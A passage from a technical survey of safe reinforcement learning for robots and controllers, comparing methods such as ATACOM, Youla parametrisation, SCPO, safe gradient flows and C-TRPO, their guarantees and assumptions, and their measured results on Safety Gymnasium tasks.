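In ATACOM with $\alpha(\mu) = \mu$, a command of 1 produces a speed of 0.71 at a distance of 1 from the wall and 0.05 at a distance of 0.05. Different commands still produce different speeds, so the gradient shrinks near the wall but stays nonzero until the robot reaches it. The sigmoid also shrinks the response near the limit, where a unit change in $\theta$ moves $p$ by about the remaining margin. That margin is in expected cost, whereas the margin in ATACOM is the robot's current distance from the wall.

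In general, the safe action has three parts. One cancels drift towards the limit, one pulls the state back when numerical errors move it off the surface, and one maps the policy's command onto the surface. *Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models Using Inductive Biases* (2025) applies the same formula to the actions of a large pretrained robot model, which is possible because the mapping doesn't depend on the policy's internals.

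ATACOM needs differentiable constraints and known dynamics for everything the robot controls directly. *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Dynamic High-Dimensional Robotic Tasks* (2022) uses learned distance functions for collision constraints that are hard to write by hand. Objects the robot doesn't control are harder to deal with. Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues placed a simulated robot among ten obstacles that moved in a fixed pattern, at up to the robot's own top speed. The robot reached its target without a collision in 90 per cent of trials when it knew the obstacles' exact velocities, 64 per cent when it estimated them from noisy positions and 34 per cent when it treated the obstacles as stationary. Even with exact velocities, it sometimes had no safe action left.

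The function $\alpha$ sets how strongly ATACOM deforms the action space. In a test with one fixed obstacle, no setting led to a collision during training, but with the most cautious setting the robot failed to reach its target in time. A steeper function interferes less at a distance and allowed better learning, but it requires faster control.

The main experiment used a real robot arm that learned to shoot a puck in air hockey. A policy trained in simulation scored in 87 per cent of attempts there but 12 per cent on the real table. After 3,000 further episodes on the real robot, about 24 hours of training, it scored in 71 per cent, compared with 30 per cent for a planning method. The largest constraint violation in the evaluations was close to zero. In simulation, with a correct model of the arm, 0.1 per cent of training episodes broke a constraint, mainly because control ran at only 50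 updates per second and the arm did not follow its commands exactly. Models that set the arm's top speed too high generally led to more violations.

### Controllers that are all stable

If "safe" means stable, so that the system settles down after a disturbance, control engineers have long had a parametrisation of all safe controllers. Suppose a quantity $y$ changes as $y_{t+1} = 1.2\,y_t + a_t + n_t$, where $a_t$ is the control action and $n_t$ is a random disturbance. Without control, $y$ grows by 20 per cent per step. A base controller $a_t = -0.7\,y_t$ halves it at each step. If learning adds a term $q\,y_t$ to the action, each step multiplies $y$ by $0.5 + q$, and the system is unstable when $q$ exceeds 0.5.

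The Youla parametrisation adds a response to the surprise instead, meaning the difference between the measured $y_t$ and the value predicted from the previous step:

$$a_t = -0.7\,y_t + q\,\big(y_t - 1.2\,y_{t-1} - a_{t-1}\big).$$

If the model is right, the expression in brackets equals the past disturbance $n_{t-1}$, which the controller cannot influence. The system then becomes $y_{t+1} = 0.5\,y_t + q\,n_{t-1} + n_t$, which is stable for every $q$.

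More generally, any stable system $Q$ can replace the number $q$. *Learning over All Stabilizing Nonlinear Controllers for a Partially-Observed Linear System* (2021) states the classical result that every stabilising controller for a linear system has this form, and that the system's response is linear in $Q$. *MAD* (2025) uses a nonlinear version of this result to separate the problem of stability from the search for a good policy.

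$Q$ must stay stable during learning. Furieri (2026), in *Characterizing all locally exponentially stabilizing controllers*, ensures this by giving each internal mode a decay rate of $\varepsilon + \log(1+e^{\theta})$, which exceeds $\varepsilon$ for every $\theta$. This works the same way as the sigmoid construction. When the rate is close to $\varepsilon$, the gap between them and its slope in $\theta$ are both about $e^{\theta}$, so distance in $\theta$ has a curvature of about one over the squared gap.

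In *React to Surprises*, Barbara, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a recurrent equilibrium network for $Q$, which is stable for every choice of its weights. They tested it on a control problem whose best controller is close to the edge of instability, and compared it with a network that reacted to the measurements directly. In ten runs, the policies built on $Q$ converged smoothly to nearly the best possible cost. The other network never got close to that cost and was often unstable during training. Some of its policies looked stable over the 100 seconds used for training but diverged in longer tests.

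This approach excludes few useful policies, but it needs a base controller that already stabilises the system and, when the state is only partly visible, an observer that estimates it. Furieri requires only a linear controller that works near the target, but guarantees stability only if the system starts in some region around the target, whose size is unknown. The recurrent equilibrium network also has to solve an equation at every step, which Barbara and colleagues say can be slow for large models.

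The model has to be accurate too. If the true growth factor in the example is 1.3 instead of 1.2, the surprise contains a tenth of the previous $y$, and the system becomes unstable for $q$ above 4. Barbara and colleagues handle uncertain models by limiting how strongly $Q$ may react, which excludes some good controllers along with the dangerous ones.

Stability also does not keep the agent away from obstacles. With $q = 10$ and a correct model, a single disturbance of size 1 pushes $y$ to 10.5 before it dies away, so the agent would hit a wall at 5. In Furieri's test, a cart balancing a pendulum had to pass two obstacles, and only a penalty in the objective discouraged collisions. The stable parametrisation did help training. An ordinary network added to the same base controller became unstable and failed on one of five random seeds.

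### Safe regions in weight space

The remaining methods leave the network as it is and confine its updates. Projecting the weights onto the set of all safe weights after each step takes a lot of computation for large networks, because the set of stabilising policies is often highly non-convex (*Youla-REN*, 2021). *Constrained Policy Optimization via Sampling-Based Weight-Space Projection* (Cao, Borrelli and Joa, 2025) instead uses only a small safe region around the current weights.

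They start from a trusted safe controller and add a network whose output is initially zero. Safety measures $v_j(\theta)$, calculated from test runs, are negative or zero for safe policies. If $\ell_j$ is an upper bound on the curvature of $v_j$, a change $x$ in the weights is certainly safe when

$$v_j(\theta) + \nabla v_j(\theta)^\top x + \frac{\ell_j}{2}\lVert x\rVert^2 \le 0 \quad\text{for every } j .$$

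Each condition describes a ball, and the algorithm, SCPO, moves to the point in the intersection of these balls closest to where a plain gradient step would land. The starting policy is safe and each step from a safe policy leads to another safe policy, so by induction every policy is safe.

The size of the region depends on $\ell_j$. In the one-state example, the parameter is the log-odds of $p$ and the agent starts at $p = 0.20$. A correct bound of 0.1 lets the agent move to $p = 0.2498$ in one update, and an overcautious bound of 1 stops it at 0.233. With a bound of zero, which ignores curvature as CPO and PCPO do, the agent would reach 0.255, which is over the limit.

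$\ell_j$ is unknown for a neural network, so SCPO estimates it from recent updates. It also replaces the unknown gradients of $v_j$ with the measured effects of these updates and looks for the best combination of the updates. The size of this search problem depends on the number of stored updates and constraints, not on the size of the network. If the resulting policy fails the safety test, SCPO raises $\ell_j$ and tries again.

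SCPO therefore runs policies before establishing whether they are safe. Its pseudocode tests the plain gradient step before any projection, which is harmless in a simulator but not on a real machine. The induction covers only the policies the algorithm adopts, not all those it runs, and only in the situations tested. Cao and colleagues test a selected set of critical scenarios.

In a control experiment by Cao and colleagues, the network learned to imitate a deliberately harmful expert. Its behaviour moved towards the expert's, but it still stabilised the system from the states where the original controller did. The expert failed from many of those states. Cao and colleagues call the method conservative because the projection can reject a harmful direction but does not find a better one.

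### Gradient steps that keep part of the margin

Safe gradient flows apply the idea behind control barrier functions to the training process itself. The policy's parameters take the place of the robot, and the cost limit takes the place of the wall. Training may then reduce the margin at most at a rate proportional to what remains of it. Allibhoy and Cortés developed the flow for general constrained optimisation, and Mestres and colleagues turned it into a learning algorithm for limits on expected cost. With $g$ and $h$ for the gradients of expected reward and cost, and $u$ for the margin, each update solves

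$$\text{maximise } g^\top x - \frac{1}{2\eta}\lVert x\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad h^\top x + \frac{1}{2\eta}\lVert x\rVert^2 \le \alpha\eta\,u .$$

For a single constraint, the solution has a closed form. If the step size $\eta$ is small enough for the curvature of the expected cost, the quadratic term compensates for the error of the linear prediction, and every update preserves at least a fraction $1 - \alpha\eta$ of the margin. C3PO's cap similarly limits how much of the margin an update is predicted to use.

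In the one-state example with log-odds, $\eta = 5$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, a plain gradient step would move $p$ from 0.20 to 0.357. The safe step moves it to 0.224, which leaves slightly more than half the margin. Mestres and colleagues allow updates to use up to 50 per cent of the margin in one task and 90 per cent in the other, far more than C3PO's 5 per cent.

In the first task, where training started from a safe policy, 99.96 per cent of the policies counted as safe, compared with 99.88 per cent for CPO and at most 85 per cent for a multiplier method. Over 1,500 updates, the difference from CPO is about one unsafe policy per run. The gain in reward was also small in this task but large in the second, which started from unsafe policies. The version of CPO tested measured distance in raw parameters instead of KL divergence, so the comparison doesn't show how CPO would perform with its usual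 trust region.

The algorithm used 100 new episodes per update in the first task and 200 in the second, for totals of 150,000 and 800,000 episodes. *Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Anytime Safety Guarantees via Robust Safe Gradient Flow* (2025) develops a version that can also learn from data collected by other policies.

Sampling matters less if the constraint has a known formula. Chen and colleagues use a safe gradient flow to train a linear controller together with its safety layer. The flow keeps the controller stabilising, a condition they can check exactly from a known model, and the safety layer keeps the robot away from obstacles. Only the objective relies on sampled trajectories, so a poor estimate can slow learning but cannot make the controller unstable. In a simulation with five obstacles, the robot could get stuck at three stable resting points before training. After training,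 every remaining resting point was unstable, and the robot reached its target from every sampled starting position.

### What each construction costs

| Method | What it limits | What it requires | Effect on learning | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squashed parameters | Anything with a known formula | The formula | Gradient vanishes at the limit | Almost none |
| Action-correcting layer | Every state | Dynamics and a clearance function | No gradient in blocked directions; new resting points | A formula or quadratic program per action |
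| ATACOM | Every state | Dynamics and differentiable constraints | Commands have less effect near the limit | A matrix decomposition per action, at 50 to 100 Hz |
| Youla parametrisation | Instability | A model and a stabilising controller | Little distortion, few policies lost | A prediction and a stable network per action |
| SCPO | Failures in test scenarios | A safe controller and a harmless way to test | Shorter steps, no new directions | Test runs and a small program per update |
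| Safe gradient flow | Expected cost, or another smooth constraint | A safe start and a bound on curvature | Slower approach to the limit | Many episodes if the constraint is sampled |
| C-TRPO | Expected cost | A safe start and a cost signal | Slower approach to the limit | A cost critic and a linear solve per update |

Computation time per action rarely determines which method to use. On the quadrotor, replacing the quadratic program with ATACOM's direct formula saved only 7 minutes in a 5-hour training run, because the learning algorithm took up most of the time. The prior knowledge a method requires matters more. A designer who has a good model of a robot arm and can write down where it must not go should use that knowledge, since C-TRPO would have to experience collisions to learn about them. If the harm depends on unknown dynamics, or is acceptable at a low rate, the methods that check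 single states don't fit the problem.

The two approaches can also work together. Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues note that ATACOM considers only one step at a time, so a robot can get trapped between obstacles, and they suggest limiting cumulative cost to handle such long-term problems. C-TRPO could impose that limit on a robot that already has a safety layer by treating the layer as part of the environment. The layer's corrections cannot increase the KL divergence between two policies' actions, so a trust region on the requested actions would still bound the change in behaviour. The trust region would be stricter than necessary wherever the layer turns many different requests into the same action.

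## What is guaranteed, and under which assumptions

Milosevic and colleagues prove two theorems about C-TRPO's geometry. Both concern an idealised agent that has exact gradients and takes infinitely small steps, so that its parameters follow the flow

$$\frac{\mathrm d\theta}{\mathrm dt} = H(\theta)^{+}\,\nabla V_r(\theta), \qquad H = F + \beta\,\phi''(u)\,h h^\top .$$

The matrix $H^{+}$ is the pseudo-inverse, which replaces the inverse when several parameter changes have the same effect on the policy. The safety theorem guarantees that a flow starting strictly within the cost limit never leaves the safe set. The convergence theorem guarantees that its expected reward approaches the highest that any safe policy can achieve.

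### Why the flow stays safe and reaches the optimum

Both proofs work with occupancy measures instead of parameters, which makes the search for the best safe policy a linear program. If the parameters can represent every policy, the occupancy measure $d_t$ follows the same path however the policies are parameterized. This path is a Hessian gradient flow, meaning steepest ascent with distances measured by the Hessian (the second derivatives) of a convex function, here $\Phi_{\mathrm C}$. Milosevic and colleagues take both results from the general theory of such flows, but the core argument is short and starts from the central path, on which the gradient of $\Phi_{\mathrm C}$ at time $t$ is its initial gradient plus $t$ times the reward.

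This sum is finite at any finite time, but the slope of $\Phi_{\mathrm C}$ is infinite at the cost limit. The flow therefore cannot reach the limit in finite time, and it cannot cross the limit without reaching it.

For convergence, recall that $d_t$ maximises the reward minus $1/t$ times the divergence from $d_0$. Compare the flow's policy $\pi_t$ with any fixed, strictly safe policy $\pi'$ that has occupancy measure $d'$. Since the divergence is never negative,

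$$V_r(\pi_t) \ge V_r(\pi') - \frac1t\,D_{\Phi_{\mathrm C}}(d'\,\|\,d_0).$$

The last term vanishes as $t$ grows, so in the long run the flow does at least as well as every strictly safe policy. Some of these policies are almost optimal. For example, mixing 99 per cent of the best safe occupancy measure with 1 per cent of the initial one gives up only 1 per cent of the possible gain and keeps at least 1 per cent of the initial safety margin.

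### Which optimum the flow selects

When several safe policies are optimal, the flow converges to the one with the smallest safe divergence from the initial policy. Suppose there is one state and three actions. A risky action brings reward 1 at cost 1, a harmless action brings reward 1 at no cost, and idling brings nothing. With a cost limit of 0.25, every policy that never idles and takes the risky action at most a quarter of the time is optimal.

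If the agent starts with probabilities of 0.2 for the risky action, 0.4 for the harmless one and 0.4 for idling, TRPO's geometry keeps the ratio between the two rewarded actions at 1 to 2. The agent therefore ends up taking the risky action with probability one third, which is over the limit. With the safe divergence and $\beta = 1$, that probability ends at 0.222 for the barrier $x\log x$ and at 0.202 for $-\log x$. The agent stays below the limit because moving closer to it would not increase the reward. Milosevic and colleagues show that, in general, the selected policy is exactly at a cost limit only where optimality requires it.

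If every optimal policy is at the limit, whether the selection rule identifies a single policy depends on the barrier function. With $-\log x$, the divergence is infinite for all of them, so the formula doesn't single one out. With $x\log x$, the barrier term is finite and the same for all of them, so the KL part determines which one is selected.

### What breaks without each assumption

Assuming exact gradients also means assuming that the agent knows its margin, the gap between its expected cost and the limit, exactly. If the agent always underestimates its expected cost by 0.01, it follows the flow for a limit of 0.26 instead of 0.25, and in the one-state example it converges to an unsafe policy. Random errors in the estimate can carry the agent over the limit at any time.

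With finite steps, the agent can jump over the region where the barrier is steep, as the full step from $p = 0.24$ did with $x\log x$. An exact trust region would prevent this, but the convergence theorem covers only the flow.

The start has to be strictly safe, and after a violation neither theorem applies until recovery has restored a positive margin.

The proofs also assume that every policy visits every state. This holds if the agent can start in any state, since the frequency of a state is at least $(1-\gamma)\mu(s)$. It fails in the two-decision example, where an agent that always stops at the first decision never reaches the second. Policies that stop there and differ only in their choices at the second decision have the same occupancy measure, so policies and occupancy measures no longer correspond one-to-one. With exact gradients, the natural gradient compensates for rare visits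 by dividing by their frequency, but a learning agent cannot make this correction for a state where it has recorded no visits.

The last assumption is that the parametrisation can represent every policy and can change it in any direction. A table with one number per state and action satisfies this, but a neural network for a robot does not. Suppose a network has to use the same probability $p$ of taking an action in two equally frequent situations. The action brings a reward of 1 in one situation, and no reward and a cost of 1 in the other. The cost limit of 0.25 restricts $p$ to at most 0.5, for an average reward of 0.25, whereas an agent that could tell the situations apart would earn 0.5 at no cost. Networks can also get stuck in local optima. Milosevic and Scherf leave to future work both guarantees for parametric policies and the extension of the geometry to continuous spaces.

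The safety theorem is less dependent on this assumption than its proof suggests. Under the flow, the margin changes at the rate $-h^\top H^{+} g$, where $g$ is the reward gradient. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$\left|\frac{\mathrm du}{\mathrm dt}\right| \le \frac{a}{\sqrt{\beta\,\phi''(u)}},$$

where $a$ is the root mean square of the reward advantages. For $-\log x$ the right-hand side is $a\,u/\sqrt\beta$. If the advantages are bounded, the margin can shrink no faster than exponentially and never reaches zero in finite time, however limited the network is. For $x\log x$ the right-hand side is proportional to $\sqrt u$, which doesn't rule out reaching the limit. One then needs a further condition, for instance that the cost gradient does not vanish near the limit. A small network can therefore cost the agent the optimum without costing it safety, provided the gradients are exact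 and the steps infinitely small.

### Bounds for a single update

For steps of finite size, Milosevic and colleagues adapt CPO's worst-case bounds. If a safe policy $\pi$ is updated to $\pi'$ with radius $\delta$, then

$$V_r(\pi') \ge V_r(\pi) - \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\epsilon_r ,$$

where $\epsilon_r$ is the largest average reward advantage, in absolute value, that the new policy has in any state. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the factor in front of $\epsilon_r$ is 14.0.

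The bound for cost has the same form, but the barrier tightens it. Let $B$ be the value of the barrier bracket in the substitute divergence. The barrier uses up $\beta B$ of the radius, which leaves at most $\delta - \beta B$ for the KL divergence:

$$V_c(\pi') \le V_c(\pi) + \mathbb{A}_c(\pi') + \frac{\sqrt{2(\delta-\beta B)}\,\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\epsilon_c .$$

The table applies this to the one-state example, starting from $p = 0.20$ with a limit of 0.25 and $\beta = 1$. The true cost of each new policy equals the predicted cost.

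| Update | Predicted cost | Bound with the full radius | Bound with the KL divergence actually used |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 0.250 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| C-TRPO, $x\log x$ | 0.226 | 0.58 | 0.38 |
| C-TRPO, $-\log x$ | 0.207 | 0.30 | 0.22 |

Only the last entry is below the limit, so the bound certifies only that update. We can insert any method's measured KL divergence into the bound, as the CPO row shows. The barrier helps because it makes steps towards the limit so short that their KL divergence is very small.

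This example is the most favourable case, since the agent can move only towards the limit or away from it. In the earlier example with two directions, where C-TRPO with $x\log x$ moves mostly along the limit, the barrier takes up only about 4 per cent of $\delta$, and the factor falls from 14.0 to 13.7. As $\beta$ grows, the update adapts so that $\beta B$ goes to zero, and the agent still uses the full radius to move along the limit. The bound therefore does not rule out an increase in cost for very large $\beta$, although Milosevic and colleagues write that it does. Their claim would be true if $B$ stayed fixed as $\beta$ grew.

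The bound is usually useless on a real task. If a step in a hazard costs 1 and the new policy is expected to add a tenth of a hazard step in the worst state, the bound allows the average cost per step to rise by 1.4, although that average can never exceed 1. To keep the error term below 0.05 for the same advantage, the KL part of the radius would have to be about 0.00001, a thousandth of the usual value. Nobody can measure $\epsilon_c$, because it is a maximum over all states, including those the agent has never visited. The bound also assumes that the advantages are exact, so it leaves out sampling error.

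### Guarantees that include sampling error

Usmanova, As and colleagues (2022), in *Log Barriers for Safe Black-box Optimization with Application to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, prove safety for an algorithm that sees only noisy measurements. Their LB-SGD has the same kind of objective as IPO, with $\eta$ as the weight of the barrier, but it chooses the step length differently. If $s$ is the slope of the cost along the step and $M$ an upper bound on its curvature, a length of at most

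$$\frac{u}{2|s| + \sqrt{M u}}$$

preserves at least half the margin. In the one-state example with log-odds as the parameter, a margin of 0.05 and $M = 0.1$, the agent may move from $p = 0.20$ to 0.221, which leaves 57 per cent of the margin. With noisy data, LB-SGD inserts a cautiously low estimate of the margin and a cautiously high one of the slope. A second condition limits the step by the local curvature of the barrier.

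If the starting policy is safe and bounds are known on how fast the reward and the cost can change, every policy that the algorithm tries is safe with a chosen high probability. To come within $\varepsilon$ of satisfying the first-order conditions for an optimum, the algorithm needs on the order of $\varepsilon^{-3}$ updates with $\varepsilon^{-4}$ measurements each, or $\varepsilon^{-7}$ measurements in total. Each update needs so many measurements because the barrier's gradient divides one noisy estimate by another, the margin, and when the margin is small, a small error in it changes the gradient a lot.

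Ni and Kamgarpour (2023), in *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes*, apply LB-SGD to policy gradients and prove that the final policy is close to globally optimal, using on the order of $\varepsilon^{-6}$ samples up to logarithmic factors. Ten times the accuracy takes about a million times the data. They report that safe exploration needs more samples by a factor of $\varepsilon^{-2}$ than the best policy-gradient method that guarantees only zero violation on average. Under that weaker guarantee, half the policies may exceed the limit if the other half stay far enough below it.

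Their result needs more than a known safe start:

- The log-probabilities of actions must have bounded first and second derivatives with respect to the parameters.
- Near a limit, some direction must increase all the small margins at no less than a fixed rate. Otherwise the agent can get exponentially close to the limit, where accurate gradients take an enormous number of samples.
- The nonzero eigenvalues of the Fisher matrix must stay above a positive constant. Softmax policies violate this as they become deterministic. In the one-state example with log-odds, the matrix is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.19 at the cost limit but only 0.001 for a cautious start at $p = 0.001$.
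- The policy class must be rich enough. Its approximation error remains in the final result, however much data the agent collects.

The constants matter as much as the exponent. For $m$ constraints, the sample bound contains the factor $(1-\gamma)^{-10-12m}$, which for one constraint is $10^{22}$ at $\gamma = 0.9$ and $10^{44}$ at $\gamma = 0.99$. By comparison, Milosevic and colleagues train for $10^7$ steps. Worst-case analyses are often loose, and Ni and Kamgarpour leave open whether the large sample requirement comes from safe exploration itself or from their algorithm and its analysis. In their gridworld experiment, both LB-SGD and IPO stayed safe, but IPO did so only after they tuned its step size by hand, whereas LB-SGD set its own.

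C-TRPO has no comparable result. Milosevic and colleagues observe that violations become rarer as training proceeds and suggest that cost regret might grow more slowly than the number of updates, but they leave the analysis to future research. However, C-TRPO's flow converges to the optimum, whereas LB-SGD with a fixed $\eta$, like IPO, stops short of it.

### What a limit on expected cost leaves out

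All these guarantees concern an average over runs. *TRC* (Kim and Oh, 2022) illustrates this limitation with two policies whose total costs have the same mean but different variances. Both policies satisfy the same limit on the mean, but if the system fails above a certain cost, the policy with the higher variance fails more often.

Suppose a steady policy has a cost of 20 in every run, while an erratic one has a cost of zero in 95 per cent of runs and 400 in the remaining 5 per cent. Both have an expected cost of 20, so under a limit of 25 on expected cost, both are safe with a margin of 5, and C-TRPO's barrier is equally strong around each. But if the robot breaks whenever a run's cost exceeds 100, the erratic policy will break it in 5 per cent of runs.

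| Measure | Steady policy | Erratic policy |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | 20 | 20 |
| Runs that cost more than 100 | 0% | 5% |
| Standard deviation | 0 | 87 |
| Average of the worst 5% of runs | 20 | 400 |
| The same average from a Gaussian formula | 20 | 200 |
| Cantelli's bound on runs above 100 | 0% | 54% |

The average of the worst share $\alpha$ of runs is the conditional value at risk (CVaR). Kim and Oh keep CPO's trust region and replace the limit on expected cost with a limit on CVaR. To estimate CVaR for policies the agent has not run, they assume that total cost follows a Gaussian distribution, so that the mean $\mu_C$ and the standard deviation $\sigma_C$ determine it:

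$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = \mu_C + k_\alpha\,\sigma_C, \qquad k_{0.05} \approx 2.06 .$$

An additional critic predicts the squared cost, which is used to compute the variance. Kim and Oh derive an upper bound on the new policy's CVaR, then drop its divergence term because keeping it would make the steps very small. TRPO makes the same compromise. The Gaussian assumption is the larger weakness because it halves the estimated CVaR of the erratic policy.

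Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, avoid assuming a distribution. They require that a run's total cost exceed a limit $\ell$ with probability at most $\varepsilon$. Cantelli's inequality bounds this probability by $\sigma_C^2/(\sigma_C^2 + (\ell-\mu_C)^2)$ for any distribution with a mean below $\ell$, so it suffices that

$$\ell - \mu_C \ge \sigma_C\sqrt{\frac1\varepsilon - 1} .$$

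For $\varepsilon = 0.02$, Cantelli's test requires the mean cost to be at least seven standard deviations below the limit, whereas about two would be enough for a Gaussian distribution. The test therefore rejects some policies that meet the target. For example, with $\ell = 100$, a policy whose cost is 400 in 1 per cent of runs and zero otherwise meets the 2 per cent target but fails the test.

Counting the runs that exceed the limit gives a very noisy gradient. At a rate of 2 per cent, a batch of 100 runs contains two such runs on average, and about 13 per cent of batches contain none. By contrast, every run with some cost contributes to the mean and variance. This advantage disappears if the catastrophe is the only cost, because most runs then have zero cost and provide no warning.

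Tangri and Calliess tested their algorithm, Canary, on three simulated tasks with a threshold of 2 per cent and 30 random seeds each. In the second half of training, 0.2, 1.1 and 1.6 per cent of runs exceeded the limit, compared with 3.0, 6.0 and 4.1 per cent for a version of CPO that counts violations. Canary also earned less reward than CPO on every task, including 81 against 203 on a task with a four-legged robot. On that task, a Gaussian distribution with the same mean and variance would have understated the violation rate by a factor of about two million.

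Canary has a worst-case bound for each update, modelled on CPO's. The bound grows without limit as the cost discount factor approaches 1. Tangri and Calliess use exactly 1 in their experiments, so it provides no guarantee for those runs. It also omits estimation error.

C-TRPO could limit the probability that a run's total cost crosses $\ell$ without any new theory. If the state includes the cost accumulated so far, the designer can assign a new cost of 1 at the moment of crossing and 0 otherwise. Apart from discounting, the expected new cost is the probability of crossing. It is linear in the occupancy measure of the enlarged problem, so the same geometry applies. The margin is again hard to estimate, because crossings are rare.

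### Safe now, and safe later

A car that is 24 metres from an obstacle has not hit anything. If it is travelling at 20 metres per second and can brake at 8 metres per second squared, it needs 25 metres to stop, so a collision is certain. Hao, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees*, distinguish states that are safe now from states from which the policy stays safe forever. They call the latter feasible and train a critic to recognise them. Its target is

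$$R(s) = v(s) + \gamma\,\big(1-v(s)\big)\,\mathbb{E}\,R(s'),$$

where $v(s)$ is zero in safe states and rises towards 1 with the severity of a violation. The risk $R(s)$ is zero exactly when the policy never violates a constraint from $s$ onwards.

An ordinary discounted cost that is positive in every unsafe state has this property too, so how the method uses the signal matters most. Expected-cost methods allow any value up to the limit, while Hao and colleagues try to make the risk as low as possible. Discounting still makes distant danger look small. For a yes-or-no violation at $\gamma = 0.99$, a certain collision 25 steps away gives a risk of 0.78, but one 500 steps away gives only 0.007, which a learned critic can easily estimate as zero.

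Hao and colleagues' algorithm, CCPO, computes one gradient that raises reward and another that lowers risk. If the two conflict, it removes from each the part that opposes the other, then adds the remainders, weighted so that both contribute equally. They prove that this update both increases reward and reduces risk if the gradients are exact and the step is small enough. Under a further condition on the risk gradient, a finite number of updates brings the policy close to the lowest risk its parameters allow. That risk may not be zero, and the intermediate policies may be unsafe.

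The guaranteed progress shrinks as the gradients become more opposed. For gradients of length 1, the gain per unit of step size is 0.375 at an angle of 120 degrees, but only 0.015 at 170 degrees. When the gradients are almost exactly opposed, CCPO follows the risk gradient alone. In the one-state example it would end at $p = 0$, which is right if no harm is acceptable but wasteful if a harm rate of 0.25 is acceptable.

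When CCPO used sampled gradients on four navigation tasks, between 0.3 and 4.9 per cent of its episodes still violated a constraint in the last tenth of training. CPO's rates ranged from 4.8 to 50 per cent, though it was designed to enforce a limit on cost, not to eliminate violations.

### When the cost measures the wrong thing

Each of these guarantees applies to the cost as the designer defined it and the sensors recorded it. If a sensor misses one collision in five at random, a measured cost of 0.25 corresponds to a true cost of 0.31. More data makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct this error, so even LB-SGD's high-probability guarantee then applies to the measured cost rather than the true cost. The same error affects tail constraints.

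Errors that depend on behaviour are more dangerous, because training can exploit them. Suppose a camera records collisions in only one half of a room, and the agent gets more reward for moving fast in both halves. The safe divergence restricts speeding up in the recorded half but not in the other, where speeding up counts as a step parallel to the limit. In the earlier example with two directions, TRPO moves 0.100 along the limit per update and C-TRPO with $x\log x$ moves 0.138. If the unrecorded harm grows in proportion to that movement, C-TRPO increases it 38 per cent more than TRPO does, while increasing the recorded harm far less.

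Total harm in this example is still lower with C-TRPO, but neither the margin nor the cost regret would reveal the part of the harm that is growing. To detect it, the designer needs a second measure of harm that the agent is not trained on, such as human review of a random sample of runs.

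## Measured results and costs

Milosevic and colleagues trained C-TRPO and nine other algorithms on eight Safety Gymnasium tasks. In the four locomotion tasks, a simulated ant, half-cheetah, humanoid or hopper earns reward for the distance it covers and incurs a cost for every time step it spends above a speed limit. In the four navigation tasks, a robot has to reach goals (PointGoal), press buttons (CarButton), push a box (PointPush) or drive in circles (RacecarCircle) while avoiding hazards or staying within boundaries. The cost limit was 25 per episode. They trained every method for 10 million steps per task, with five random seeds. The C3PO paper uses the same tasks, cost limit, training length and number of seeds.

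An episode usually lasts 1,000 steps, so a limit of 25 lets a walking robot exceed its speed limit about 2.5 per cent of the time. Kanwar and colleagues object that a number like 25 turns the definition of safety into a tuning parameter, so they ran C-TRPO with a limit of zero. That comparison doesn't test C-TRPO's trust region, because the algorithm takes only recovery steps when the limit is zero.

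### Three ways to count violations

Final cost reflects only the end of training, cost regret the total excess, and violation frequency the share of unsafe updates after the first 30 per cent. Three invented runs of 500 updates, with a limit of 25, show how far these measures can disagree:

| Run | Final cost | Cost regret | Violation frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of 125 for 10 updates, then 20 | 20 | 1,000 | 0% |
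| Alternates between 26 and 24 | 24 | 250 | 50% |
| Cost of 15 until the last 10 updates, then 40 | 40 | 150 | 3% |

Each of the three runs is the worst on one measure. The ranking of real runs also depends on the measure. On HalfCheetah, P3O ended with a cost of 27.0, above the limit, and CPO ended below it, at 23.1, but CPO's cost regret was five times as large. In experiments by Belouadah and colleagues, CSPO finished on Ant with an average cost of 24.5, just within the limit, but averaged about 120 violations per run.

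Final cost matters most for an agent that trains in a simulator, while cost regret is more informative for one that learns on a real machine. However, cost regret is the same for one update with an excess of 100 as for a hundred updates with an excess of 1, although only the first may break the robot. It also excludes all harm below the cost limit. Over 10 million steps, a limit of 25 per 1,000-step episode permits 250,000 steps above the speed limit. If each update used 20 such episodes, CPO's extra regret on Ant compared with C-TRPO amounts to about 22,000 more such steps.

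### C-TRPO against CPO, PCPO and P3O

The first table gives the final reward of each method, with the final cost in brackets. The second gives cost regret.

| Task | C-TRPO | CPO | PCPO | P3O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,099 (18.8) | 3,107 (25.1) | 1,710 (17.7) | 3,122 (21.2) |
| HalfCheetah | 2,834 (20.0) | 2,824 (23.1) | 1,228 (17.0) | 3,020 (27.0) |
| Humanoid | 5,513 (12.2) | 5,570 (16.2) | 4,632 (9.4) | 5,492 (4.2) |
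| Hopper | 1,669 (20.4) | 1,696 (25.7) | 1,285 (27.8) | 1,634 (14.6) |
| RacecarCircle | 30.3 (21.7) | 29.8 (23.1) | 6.9 (15.8) | 0.9 (13.1) |
| PointGoal | 20.9 (29.6) | 20.4 (28.2) | 18.8 (28.9) | 5.7 (17.1) |
| CarButton | 1.0 (36.8) | 1.1 (33.5) | 0.1 (41.4) | 0.2 (40.9) |
| PointPush | 0.9 (27.1) | 0.7 (28.9) | 1.3 (20.3) | 0.7 (14.1) |

| Task | C-TRPO | CPO | PCPO | P3O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
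| Ant | 244 | 1,324 | 251 | 11 |
| HalfCheetah | 105 | 1,142 | 81 | 228 |
| Humanoid | 186 | 117 | 56 | 0 |
| Hopper | 1,056 | 3,568 | 1,423 | 14 |
| RacecarCircle | 1,466 | 2,247 | 4,060 | 1,368 |
| PointGoal | 2,460 | 2,532 | 2,674 | 1,215 |
| CarButton | 6,300 | 6,067 | 7,334 | 12,134 |
| PointPush | 2,626 | 2,701 | 1,825 | 832 |

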